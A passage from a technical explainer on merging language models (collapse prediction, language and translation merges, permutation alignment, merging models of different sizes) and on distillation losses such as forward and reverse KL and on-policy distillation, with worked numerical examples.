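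The measure did help in choosing which adapters to merge. In one group of eight, the worst-hit task lost 71% of its score. Replacing that task's adapter with others whose hidden states were closer to the rest of the group cut the worst loss to 18–19%.

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, found a warning sign in the weights after all. They first rescale the task vectors to equal length. For each weight, they then calculate the variance of the specialists' changes. If two specialists both raise a weight by 2, the variance is 0. If one lowers it by 1 and the other raises it by 1.5, the variance is about 1.56. The score for a merge of K specialists is:

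score = c × √(average variance ÷ K)

Here c is the multiplier on the averaged update. Of 22 merges from four model families, seven performed far worse than the base model, and fifteen stayed close to it or improved on it. The score passed a fixed threshold for five of the seven bad merges and none of the other fifteen. Lee and colleagues also used the same threshold to predict the outcomes of fourteen merges before testing them, and were right about twelve.

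This need not contradict Cao and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. The four conflict measures in the earlier paper are ratios or angles, which ignore how far the specialists moved from the base model, whereas the variance grows with that distance. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the size of the updates separated good merges from bad ones about as well as the variance did, while measures of sign disagreement had the opposite of the expected relationship with merge quality. The finding about update size fits the earlier result that the possible damage from averaging grows with the square of the distance between models.

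They also caused a collapse on purpose. They continued pre-training two copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B, one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. At a low learning rate, the pair still merged safely after a billion tokens each. Further training at five times that rate made both specialists better in their own fields but took the score past the threshold, and the average of the two then scored 20.3 points below the base model.

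The threshold has been tested on only a narrow range of merges. It caught five bad ones, but four of them included a model from the Qwen2.5 Coder series, and the fifth was the pair that Lee and colleagues had built themselves. It missed a merge of a maths model with a finance model that scored 37.0, compared with 68.1 for the base model.

Their repair method, PRISM, averages the task vectors and then moves every averaged change towards zero by a fixed amount for each layer, which removes any change smaller than that amount. This amount is the square root of the layer's variance times √(2 ln n), where n is the number of weights in the layer. In a layer of 100 million weights, it is about six times the typical disagreement between the specialists. In their main example, a merge of a maths model and a code model built on Qwen2.5 7B, only about 0.1% of the changes survived.

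| Model | Average of six benchmarks | Competition maths (MATH-500) | Code (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths specialist | 61.5 | 53.6 | 34.1 |
| Code specialist | 64.8 | 41.4 | 59.8 |
| Plain average | 49.5 | 5.8 | 13.4 |
| TIES | 61.1 | 24.6 | 17.7 |
| PRISM | 67.8 | 30.2 | 51.2 |

The base model scored 68.0 on the six benchmarks, so PRISM reversed the collapse, largely by undoing the merge. Its update was only 2.2% as long as the plain average, and a control that shrank the plain average evenly to the same length scored 68.1. PRISM did somewhat better than the base model on a separate set of coding tests, for example 65.9 against 62.8, which suggests it kept a little of the code specialist's skill. But most of the maths specialist's advantage was gone, and the repaired model scored lower on competition maths than either parent.

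### Adding a language

Adapting models to a language is a practical test of merging. Few languages have enough text or worked examples for developers to train a strong model from scratch, and a community that adapts one model has to start again when a better one appears. In *Merge and Conquer*, Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) tried a cheaper method. They continued pre-training a base model on about 3.5 billion tokens of one language, then merged the result with a version of the same base that its developer had instruction-tuned to follow requests.

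For Basque, the merge raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 49.3 to 58.4 on a set of multiple-choice tests. A model trained jointly on Basque text and English instructions reached 61.8. By the retention formula, measured from the original base model's score, the merged Llama kept 83% of what the Basque training had added. The same calculation gives 51% for Qwen3 14B and 29% for Qwen3 8B, so a merge that works well on one model may not work as well on another.

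Merging all four languages studied (Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish) into one model reduced the gain in each. The combined Llama scored 51.7 in Basque, only 2.4 points above the unmerged version.

The merges also lost some ability to follow instructions. On a test of explicit requests, such as to include certain words, the simple linear merge lowered Qwen3 8B's score in Galician from 76.0 to 63.1. Task arithmetic did much better on this model. Its four merges averaged 72.7 on the test, slightly above the original's 71.3, and translated into Basque better than the linear merge. But on Llama, task arithmetic was no better than the linear merge on average, and much worse in Galician. Valero and colleagues conclude that no single method is best and that developers need to test each language and model separately.

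Merging can also combine a language with another skill. Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, wanted models that could do maths in languages with no maths training data. They found that the weights that matter most for maths barely overlap with those that matter most for a language. Of the approaches they tried across three languages and four models, the most consistently successful was to train a maths expert and a language expert separately, then merge them by layer-swapping, which combines whole layers from each.

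Merging gave much worse results for translation. Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All*, fully fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5 3B on 5 to 10 million sentence pairs each, to translate between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu. They then merged these specialists and compared the result with a single model trained on all the languages together. The table gives average BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a translation matches a human one. The last column shows the merge's retention.

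| Direction | Base model | Best merge | Joint training | Specialists, each on its own language | Retention of the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Indian languages into English | 10.8 | 22.1 | 17.9 | 32.6 | 52% |
| English into four Indian languages | 2.3 | 3.6 | 11.2 | 18.2 | 8% |
| English into German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian | 19.4 | 20.9 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 27% |

When the specialists all wrote English, the merged model outscored the jointly trained one, but this was a weak comparison because the joint model reached barely half the specialists' score. When each specialist wrote a different language, the merged model fell far short of the joint one. Part of the problem with the Indian languages was that the base model could hardly write them. With languages the base model already handled better, the merged model was usable but still lost most of the gains from fine-tuning. The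 joint model matched the specialists on those languages, so one network of this size was large enough to learn all four.

Gain and colleagues traced the failure to the end of the network. The specialists used largely the same units, but those that wrote different Indian languages organised their final layer very differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, each one's average similarity to the others at that layer was between 0.10 and 0.25, compared with 0.78 to 0.89 for the specialists that wrote English. Replacing the merged model's last five layers with those of the right specialist doubled its score for writing Indian languages from 3.6 to 7.2. Replacing five other random layers raised it only to 4.2.

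This resembles the pattern in the misalignment experiments. The specialists that translated into English shared the ability to write English, and the merge preserved much of it. Each of the others wrote in a language that the rest did not. LoRA adapters did not help. Trained separately, they translated into the Indian languages almost as well as the fully fine-tuned models, but every merge of them scored below 0.1.

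### A merge that beat its parents

Merged models usually score between their parents on benchmarks. Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, found this when they merged Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with maths or code models. They also trained simple classifiers to read grammatical information from each model's last layer. The classifiers often did better on the merged models than on either parent, especially for word and sentence structure, but this extra information did not improve the merged models' benchmark scores.

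In *MERGE³*, Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) merged four models based on Mistral 7B, each specialised in one language (Italian, English, German or Dutch). They tested the merged model on translations of ARC, a set of school science questions, and reported that it beat each specialist in that specialist's own language.

| Language | Its own specialist | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 61% | 69% |
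| English | 75% | 79% |
| German | 61% | 72% |
| Dutch | 50% | 69% |

An evolutionary search found the recipe. The search starts with a set of candidate recipes, merges the models according to each, and scores the results on questions from the task. It then keeps the best recipes, mixes and alters them, and repeats. Akiba and colleagues introduced this approach for merging. Crisostomi estimates that their search, which tested 1,000 merged models on 1,000 questions each, would take 62 days on a single consumer graphics card.

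MERGE³ cuts the cost by testing each candidate on a small sample and estimating the rest with item response theory, a method from the design of school exams:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − discrimination × ability))

A question's discrimination is how strongly the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability. With a discrimination of 1, a model whose ability exceeds the question's difficulty by 1 has a 73% chance of answering correctly. The program measures the parents' abilities on the whole evaluation dataset and assumes that a merged model's ability is a weighted sum of theirs. It then needs only a few answers from each candidate to fit the weights. On Japanese maths questions, a search over 175 candidates took 10 to 21 hours. The resulting model scored 34% when the search used 20 questions per candidate and 42% when it used 100, compared with 49% for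 the full search.

Merging involves no training, but the search for a merge recipe does use task data. The search sets only a few numbers, so it can't store the answers to particular questions. It can still favour recipes that happened to do well on the questions it used. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about five points, so picking the best of many candidates favours lucky ones. Any overlap between the search questions and the test questions would inflate the final score.

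To check whether the search was merely fitting the format of the questions, Mencattini and colleagues ran it on two copies of the same Italian model. They reasoned that if the search alone could raise scores, this self-merge should improve too. Its accuracy on Italian maths questions fell, which they took as strong evidence that their other merges had moved knowledge between languages.

The control is weaker than that, because averaging a model with its copy gives the same model whatever weights the search chooses, so the search had almost nothing to select from. Merging four different models gives it many candidates, and so many more chances to find one that suits the test. The control also covered only Italian maths, while the largest gain was on Dutch science questions. The control makes it less likely that the search would improve whatever model it was given, but it can't measure how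 much of the Dutch gain came from selection.

Even if the whole gain is real, it need not be a new ability. The 50% is the Dutch specialist's score, and the English specialist may have been able to answer many of the questions that the Dutch one got wrong. A merge could reach 69% by combining the English specialist's science knowledge with the Dutch specialist's language ability, which would still be useful transfer. The merged model's Dutch score remained below the 75% that the English specialist reached in English.

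The team's maths experiments show the same kind of combination more clearly. The team merged an English maths model with models for other languages and counted an answer as correct only if it was also in the target language. The merged models beat both parents by 10–20% on this test, which each parent could fail because it lacked the other's skill.

The English result is harder to explain this way, because the merged model beat the English specialist by four points in English. The other three models may have been able to answer some questions that the specialist couldn't, or averaging may have removed some of the damage from fine-tuning, as it seems to have done in Hitit and colleagues' merges. Selection by the search could also account for a gain of that size. Testing the merged model and all its parents in every language on new questions would help to separate these explanations.

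## Merging models that were trained separately

In nearly all the merges described so far, the parents began as the same base model or came from the same training run. When two models start from different random weights, simply averaging their trained weights usually produces a model that does the task badly or not at all, even if both models have the same architecture and do the task equally well.

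### One function, many weight settings

A tiny network with two units in the middle can subtract its second input from its first. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total, or 0 if the total is negative. In network A, unit 1 copies the first input, unit 2 copies the second, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order.

| | Unit 1: input weights | Unit 1: output weight | Unit 2: input weights | Unit 2: output weight | Answer for inputs 5 and 2 |
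|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | −1 | 3 |
| Network B | (0, 1) | −1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| Average | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |

A and B agree on every input. Their average answers 0 whatever the inputs are, because the output weights have cancelled.

This freedom to reorder units is called permutation symmetry. A layer of n units has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so, as Song and Zheng note, a network with L such layers has (n!)^L weight settings that all compute the same function. For three layers of 512 units, that number has about 3,500 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

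The random starting weights largely determine which order a network ends up with, so copies of one base model share it.

### Matching the units before averaging

If two networks differ only in the order of their units, a program can reorder one network's units to match the other's and then average their weights. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this would work for most networks that ordinary training produces.

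*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gave three ways to find the reordering. The first runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs the units that respond alike. The second uses only the weights. It scores every pair of units by how similar their incoming and outgoing weights are, then picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Reordering one layer changes the scores in the next, so the program goes through the layers repeatedly until nothing changes, which takes seconds to a few minutes. The third searches for the order that gives the averaged network the lowest loss. It worked best but took much more computation.

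On the tiny network above, weight matching would swap B's units back, and the average would then equal A. On real networks, two separately trained ResNet image classifiers could be averaged after matching with no loss barrier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, but only when the networks were much wider than usual. On the larger ImageNet collection, matching cut the barrier by 67%. *Mode Combinability* (2023) notes that the original successes also depended on one type of normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network, and that Jordan and colleagues later removed this restriction.

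Ainsworth and colleagues also built working networks that no reordering could connect, so the conjecture can hold only for the kind of solution that ordinary training tends to find. A failed match is harder to interpret, because there are too many possible orders to check and the program may have missed a good one.

Most of these tests merged two networks trained on the same data, so they show that a merge can preserve a skill but not that it can combine different ones. One exception split CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, between the networks so that each saw 80% of the examples for half the classes and 20% for the other half. The merged network had a lower loss than either parent on the combined test data but was no more accurate. Training one network on all the data worked better, and so did averaging the outputs of both parents.

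### Making room for both networks

Matching similar units assumes that both networks contain similar units, which is doubtful if they learned from different data. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, instead look for an order in which the two networks interfere with each other as little as possible. Let W_A and W_B be the two networks' weights at some layer, and a and b the activations that reach it. If a program adds the networks together, the layer computes:

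(W_A + W_B)(a + b) = W_A a + W_B b + (W_A b + W_B a)

The first two terms are what each network would have computed alone. The bracketed terms are interference, where one network's weights act on the other's activations. The method reorders B's units to make these terms as small as possible. If they vanish, and each unit's response to a sum of inputs is close to the sum of its responses to the separate inputs, the merged network's output is close to the sum of its parents' outputs. Averaging gives the same result on a smaller scale, because each layer halves the weights again.

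The table shows accuracy after averaging pairs of models trained on the same data from different random starts. "Low interference" is the version of the new method that uses activations.

| Network and test | Parents | Plain average | Weight matching | Low interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard width, CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 60.9 | 80.4 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-20, 16 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 92.0 |
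| VGG-11, twice as wide, CIFAR-100 | 65.6 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 64.6 |
| ResNet-20, 32 times wider, CIFAR-100 | 74.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 73.2 |

Ito and colleagues then merged two ResNet-20 networks, one trained on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and the other on the remaining five. Each output of the merged network stood for one class from each set. Adding the reordered networks gave 83.3% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for running both parents and averaging their outputs, and 65.3% for an earlier matching method. Weight matching did worse than plain averaging in all three tests that merged networks trained on different data, presumably because it paired units that had no real counterpart.

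Capability does transfer here without a shared starting point, but the merged network seems to hold two computations side by side, and it needs enough capacity for both. The ResNet here was 16 times wider than standard. All of these networks are small image classifiers, and the paper leaves language to future work.

### Language models

Language models have more symmetries than reordering. They are transformers, in which every layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers for each token. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, point out that in many transformers this list can be rotated, so that each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones, without changing the model's function if the neighbouring weights change to match. There are infinitely many rotations, so two transformers can compute the same function and have no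 matching units.

Theus and colleagues found the first straight paths with little or no loss barrier between separately trained transformers, including GPT-2 language models, by allowing for rotations as well as reordering. The models in each pair had trained on the same task, so these paths show that the models are compatible but don't show that merging gave either one anything new. *A correlation-permutation approach for speech-music encoders model merging* (2025) aligned and merged a speech transformer with a music transformer that had different training data and objectives.

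Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, tested how much of their internal arrangement larger language models share. The first experiment reordered the coordinates of the running list in a copy of Qwen2.5 1.5B and flipped the signs of some of them, adjusting the weights so that the copy computed the same function. A LoRA adapter trained on the original model judged the sentiment of sentences with 94.5% accuracy. When the adapter was reordered and sign-flipped to match the copy, it scored 94.4% there. When it was reordered but not sign-flipped, its coordinates no longer matched the copy's, and it scored 52.3%, about the same as the model with no adapter.

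Sweeney then compared real models and found that 96% to 100% of the coordinates kept their original places among models descended from one base. Across separately pre-trained pairs, only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had a stable partner. A one-to-one matching between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, which come from the same developer but separate pre-training runs, failed on held-out text. The matching program was probably not at fault, because it recovered every coordinate when the second model was a scrambled copy of the first. But it looked only for one-to-one partners, and a rotation might align more of the coordinates.

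In a controlled study from May 2026, Vitiugin and colleagues merged models that had each been pre-trained on a single language. Every merge collapsed, and they concluded that merging requires the models to have similar representations.

Two models must be similar in a strict sense to be merged by averaging, because averaging works coordinate by coordinate. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) found that separately trained single-language versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, represented words and sentences in highly similar ways. But one of the paper's measures, centred kernel alignment, gives the same score however either model's coordinates are rotated, so two models can score as similar and still produce nonsense when averaged.

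A shared base also makes a large difference when merging models for different languages. *Grow Up and Merge* (2025) adapted a pre-trained model to separate languages and could merge the resulting models, though training one model on all the languages together worked better. A shared base doesn't guarantee a successful merge, as Gain and colleagues found with translation specialists that each wrote a different language.

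### Merging models of different sizes

The weights of two models of different sizes don't match up one to one, so they can't be averaged directly. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (Fan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways to merge such models without training or aligning units, using Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion weights.

The first expands the smaller model. A program copies its weights into a network of the larger model's shape, fills the new positions with zeros and sets the extra layers to pass their input through unchanged. The expanded model works almost exactly as before. Qwen2.5 14B scored 87.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 88.0% after expansion. The program then mixes the two:

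merged = (1 − λ) × expanded smaller model + λ × larger model

The scores on GSM8K for Qwen2.5 14B and 32B depended on λ, the larger model's share, as follows:

| λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 88.0 | 80.6 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 45.0 | 86.0 | 90.5 | 90.1 |

Two models each solve nearly 90% of the problems, but an equal mix of them solves about 1%. The two-unit network would lead us to expect this collapse. The mix works only when one model makes up nearly all of it.

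Fan and colleagues report that the merged models beat both parents on the average of sixteen benchmarks. For their headline figures, they chose the best of four mixing ratios separately for each benchmark, so no single model achieved those figures. The last column of this table gives the best single merged model, which had λ = 0.98 in every case.

| Pair | Smaller parent | Larger parent | Headline merge | Best single merge |
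|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B and 32B | 70.4 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking and 8B | 62.8 | 68.5 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 14B and 32B | 74.3 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 76.1 |

The merged model beats the better parent by 0.6 to 1.4 points, but that parent makes up 98% of the mix. The mixing ratio was also chosen on the same benchmarks used for the scores, which inflates the gain a little.

The gain probably didn't come from the smaller model's abilities. For the Qwen2.5 pair, about three-quarters of it came from two benchmarks, one for code and one for mixed reasoning, and the smaller parent scored lower than the larger on both. The Qwen3 32B merge gained most on following instructions, where its score rose from 46.5 to 53.6 although the 14B parent scored only 44.8. Using 2% random noise instead of the merge raised that score to 48.2, so noise explains some of the gain but not most of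 it. The paper doesn't report this control for the other benchmarks in these expanded merges.

The second method truncates the larger model, cutting off layers and rows of weights until it fits the smaller shape. This destroys the model's abilities, and Qwen2.5 32B cut to the size of the 14B model scored 1.1% on GSM8K, a test of school maths. Mixing 1% of a 32B model cut to 3B size into Qwen2.5 3B still raised the smaller model's average from 54.6 to 55.5, the best result for any single ratio but far below the intact 32B model's 74.2. Mixing in 2% raised GSM8K from 65.7 to 70.3, while random noise of matching size raised it to 68.1, about half as much. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, the merge gained 8.3 points and noise only 1.4. The truncated weights seem to contribute something beyond noise, but they are unlikely to transfer skill at school maths, because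 the truncated model can't do it.

### Capability relative to a history

These results support the narrow conclusion that a language model's weights carry a capability only relative to a particular arrangement of units and directions, and that so far only a shared training history has reliably given two large models the same arrangement. Size doesn't prevent merging. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* reports gains from averaging checkpoints from the same training run, in models with more than 100 billion weights. A computed alignment can replace shared history for small image networks, and a better one might eventually do so for language models.

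Distillation avoids the problem because it never compares the two models' weights. The teacher's answer "Paris" is the same word whichever units produced it, and training adjusts the student's weights to make that answer likely. Some hidden traits appear to depend on the teacher and student having the same starting weights, but ordinary skills do not.

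## How distillation trains a student on a teacher

Distillation lowers a loss in small steps, as ordinary training does, but the loss depends on the teacher. Methods differ in what they take from the teacher and in whether the teacher or the student generates the training text.

The same small example can illustrate all the losses. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, and after some piece of text the two models give them these probabilities:

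| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Student | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

### Training on the teacher's probabilities

The ordinary language-model loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the student gave to the next token in the text. If that token is A, the loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The training step moves the student's probabilities towards the target (1, 0, 0), as though no other token could have followed.

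Soft-label distillation, which Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, replaces this target with the teacher's probabilities, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The loss is the forward KL divergence:

forward KL = sum over tokens of teacher × ln(teacher ÷ student)

= 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2)

≈ 0.392 − 0.139 − 0.069 = 0.184 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise.

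Developers usually combine the two losses. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, write the mixture as:

loss = (1 − α) × language-model loss + α × KL loss

With α = 0.5 and A as the next token, the loss is 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.18, or about 0.55. Minimising it has the same effect as training on a blend of the two targets, which here is (0.85, 0.1, 0.05). If the next token were C, the blend would be (0.35, 0.1, 0.55). The real text can correct the teacher's errors, and the teacher supplies plausible alternatives that a single piece of text leaves out.

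The best mixture depends on how good the teacher is. Lu and Liu pre-trained a student with 1.7 billion weights on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers, trying values of α from 0.2 to 1. For predicting held-out text from the same source, the best α was 0.2 with every 0.7-billion-weight teacher and 0.8 with the 8-billion-weight teachers that had trained on at least 50 billion tokens. Pure distillation, with α = 1, generally did worse than a mixture.

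Developers can also flatten the probabilities by dividing the network's raw scores, called logits, by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become about (0.52, 0.28, 0.20), so the less likely tokens count for more in the loss.

### Training on the teacher's text

Soft labels require access to the teacher's probabilities and, in the simplest form, a shared vocabulary. Sequence-level distillation, which Kim and Rush described in 2016, requires neither. The teacher writes answers, and the student fine-tunes on them with the ordinary language-model loss:

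loss = −(average, over the teacher's tokens, of ln(student's probability))

If the teacher is a reasoning model, its text can include a reasoning trace, the working it writes before the answer. The student then trains on the intermediate steps as well as the answer. The Hugging Face article *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a group of models that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models on traces from its R1 model.

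Text sampled from the teacher carries the same information as soft labels, but less efficiently. In the example, the teacher writes A about seven times in ten, B twice and C once, so the average target over many samples is about (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), but each sample gives only one of the three tokens. If the teacher always writes its most likely token instead, the target is always (1, 0, 0), and the student never learns that B is a better second choice than C.

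Training on the teacher's text has another weakness, whichever form the target takes. The text contains only situations the teacher gets into. Suppose the teacher always expands a bracket correctly in the second line of a solution, but the student sometimes gets it wrong. The student must then write the third line after a mistake that never appears in its training text. It is more likely to make another error there, which takes it further from anything it has seen. *On-Policy Distillation*, a write-up by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, calls this compounding error and notes that it is worst for long answers.

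A result on imitation learning by Ross and colleagues, which *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) applies to language models, shows how large the problem can be. Suppose the student makes a first mistake with probability ε at each token and never recovers. The expected number of bad tokens in an answer of T tokens is then about ε × T² ÷ 2. If ε is one in 10,000, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about 50 bad tokens on average, and an answer of 2,000 tokens has nearly 200. A student that recovered immediately would average 0.1 and 0.2 bad tokens. Never recovering is the worst case, since real models sometimes recover from their mistakes.

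### Letting the student write

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. "Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a model's way of choosing what to do, so training is on-policy when it uses the model's own current output. Each token the student writes earns a reward:

reward = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

In the example, the reward is about +0.56 for A, −0.69 for B and −0.69 for C. The student writes A and B 40% of the time each and C 20% of the time, so its average reward is 0.4 × 0.56 − 0.4 × 0.69 − 0.2 × 0.69, or about −0.192. With the sign reversed, this is the reverse KL divergence:

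reverse KL = sum over tokens of student × ln(student ÷ teacher) ≈ 0.192 nats

Raising the average reward at a given point in the text is therefore the same as lowering the reverse KL.

The rewards also show where the student went wrong. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the right answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan is zero, because they melt. The student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, treated the question as plain arithmetic. A 235-billion-weight teacher that could solve the problem gave the largest penalties to the tokens that started the student's wrong turns. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the working before it. Reinforcement learning with an answer checker would have given only one score for the whole attempt.

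On-policy scoring also addresses compounding error, because the training text includes the student's mistakes. After a wrong line, the teacher's probabilities show how the teacher would continue, perhaps by going back to correct the line. This helps only if the teacher can recover from the mistake. Song and Zheng describe maths experiments in which a teacher's accuracy at completing a solution fell as the student-written part grew longer. In another study, keeping more of a student's faulty reasoning shifted the teacher's preference towards the student's wrong answer. Some developers therefore train the teacher on unfinished student answers before distillation begins.

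Most implementations give each token only its own reward and ignore the rewards of later tokens. An early token that scores well can therefore go unpenalized for errors it leads to later. Adding up all later rewards would account for those errors but would also be much noisier. Thinking Machines Lab tried counting later rewards and saw no improvement.

### What each direction of KL penalises

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student gives very little probability to tokens the teacher often writes. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it is large when the student often writes tokens the teacher almost never would.

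In the three-token example, both losses raise the student's score for A and lower its scores for B and C, in proportions that are nearly identical between the two losses. The choice of loss matters more when the student is too small or too limited to match the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives probabilities of 0.49 each to A and B, both good continuations, and 0.02 to C, a mistake. Suppose also that the student can only spread its probability evenly or commit to A.

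| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads evenly (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Commits to A (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that spreads its probability across the answers, even though it writes the mistake a third of the time. Reverse KL is lower for the student that commits to one good answer and almost never gives the other. Committing is usually the better of the two errors for maths or code, where one correct solution is enough, but it may not be for tasks that need variety.

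Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between forward and reverse KL, measures how far the teacher and the student each are from the average of the two and takes the mean, so it can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) reports using it instead of reverse KL because training was more stable.

NVIDIA limited the penalties differently. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a second stage of distillation in which the target is a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% frozen student. No matter how low a probability the teacher gives a token, the token's reward can't fall below ln 0.8, or about −0.22. In the three-token example, the rewards shrink to about +0.14, −0.11 and −0.11. NVIDIA used this milder signal after the student had learned from one round of teachers.

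### Scoring one token or all of them

Computing the reward takes little computation because it requires only the teacher's probability for the token that the student wrote, but the signal is noisy. The table shows how far one update would push each token's score in the three-token example, in arbitrary units, if training could adjust the scores directly.

| Token the student wrote | Chance | Reward | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
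|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | +0.56 | +0.34 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| B | 40% | −0.69 | +0.28 | −0.42 | +0.14 |
| C | 20% | −0.69 | +0.28 | +0.28 | −0.55 |
| Average | | −0.19 | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

The updates are right on average, but a single update can be wrong. When the student writes B, the update lowers the probability of B but raises that of C, which also needs to fall to match the teacher. Song and Zheng explain that a penalty on one token does not identify a good replacement. The update raises all the other tokens in proportion to the probability the student already gives them, so a good token that the student almost never uses gains little.

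Full-vocabulary distillation computes the bottom row exactly at every position. DeepSeek adopted it for the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) because single-token scoring gave noisy updates and often made training unstable. Storing a score for each of the vocabulary's roughly 128,000 tokens at every position would take too much memory, so DeepSeek stores only the activations of the teacher's last layer and rebuilds the scores from them when needed. For the largest model, these activations are 7,168 numbers per position, about 18 times fewer than the scores.

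Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, measured the difference on a student that handles both images and text. The student's average score over five subjects started at 67.6. After 50 updates, it was 68.1 when only the sampled token was scored, 69.6 with the student's 16 most likely tokens, 69.6 with the top 128, and 69.4 with the full vocabulary. Most of the benefit therefore came from comparing a few likely tokens. That may be why the single-token method, which takes far fewer computing resources, remains in use. For *Motif 3* (2026), the developers built a system that could use all the probabilities but chose to score only the sampled token.

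### Rewarding only what reinforcement learning changed

A small teacher that has had RL may solve maths problems better than a larger student that hasn't, and yet know less about everything else. Copying all its probabilities would transfer its weaknesses too. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, study a variant they call Delta-OPD, which rewards only what RL changed:

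reward = ln(teacher's probability after RL) − ln(teacher's probability before RL)

A penalty equal to the KL divergence from the student's starting version keeps the student from drifting away from what it already knew.

Suppose that RL moved the teacher from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The rewards are then about +0.34 for A, −0.41 for B and −0.69 for C. Considering this token alone, the ideal result multiplies each of the student's starting probabilities by the ratio of the teacher's new probability to its old one, then rescales them to add up to 1:

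(0.4 × 1.4, 0.4 × 0.67, 0.2 × 0.5) → (0.60, 0.29, 0.11)

The student starts from its own position and moves in the same direction the teacher did, so it does not end at the teacher's (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Bao and colleagues found that the advantage over ordinary on-policy distillation came mostly from pairs where the student was larger than the teacher. That fits the reasoning, because a larger student has more knowledge of its own to lose.

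### Shrinking a large model

Distillation is still commonly used for its oldest purpose, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Google's Gemma 3 technical report, as quoted by Hugging Face, describes distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher as part of the model's post-training. Alibaba trained smaller Qwen3 models by on-policy distillation from a large one, using about a tenth as much compute as RL.

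*OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent case, a model that reads text from documents and images. Its developers trained five teachers of 4 billion weights, one for each subject area, and distilled them into a single student of 0.8 billion. They found that scoring the student's most likely tokens worked better overall than single-token scoring, particularly for parsing documents. They suggest that a small student benefits from learning how the teacher ranks several candidate tokens.

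### Combining specialists

In most of the 2026 reports, the teachers are the same size as the student. RL makes a model better at one kind of task, but training on several kinds together can make their signals interfere, and training on them in turn can make the model lose some of what it learned first. Developers therefore train a separate copy for each subject and distil the copies into one model. In this method, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, each question goes to the teacher for its subject, which scores the student's answer.

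DeepSeek replaced a stage of mixed RL with this method for DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion weights. More than ten specialists taught the final model, with the loss:

loss = sum over specialists of weight × reverse KL(student, specialist)

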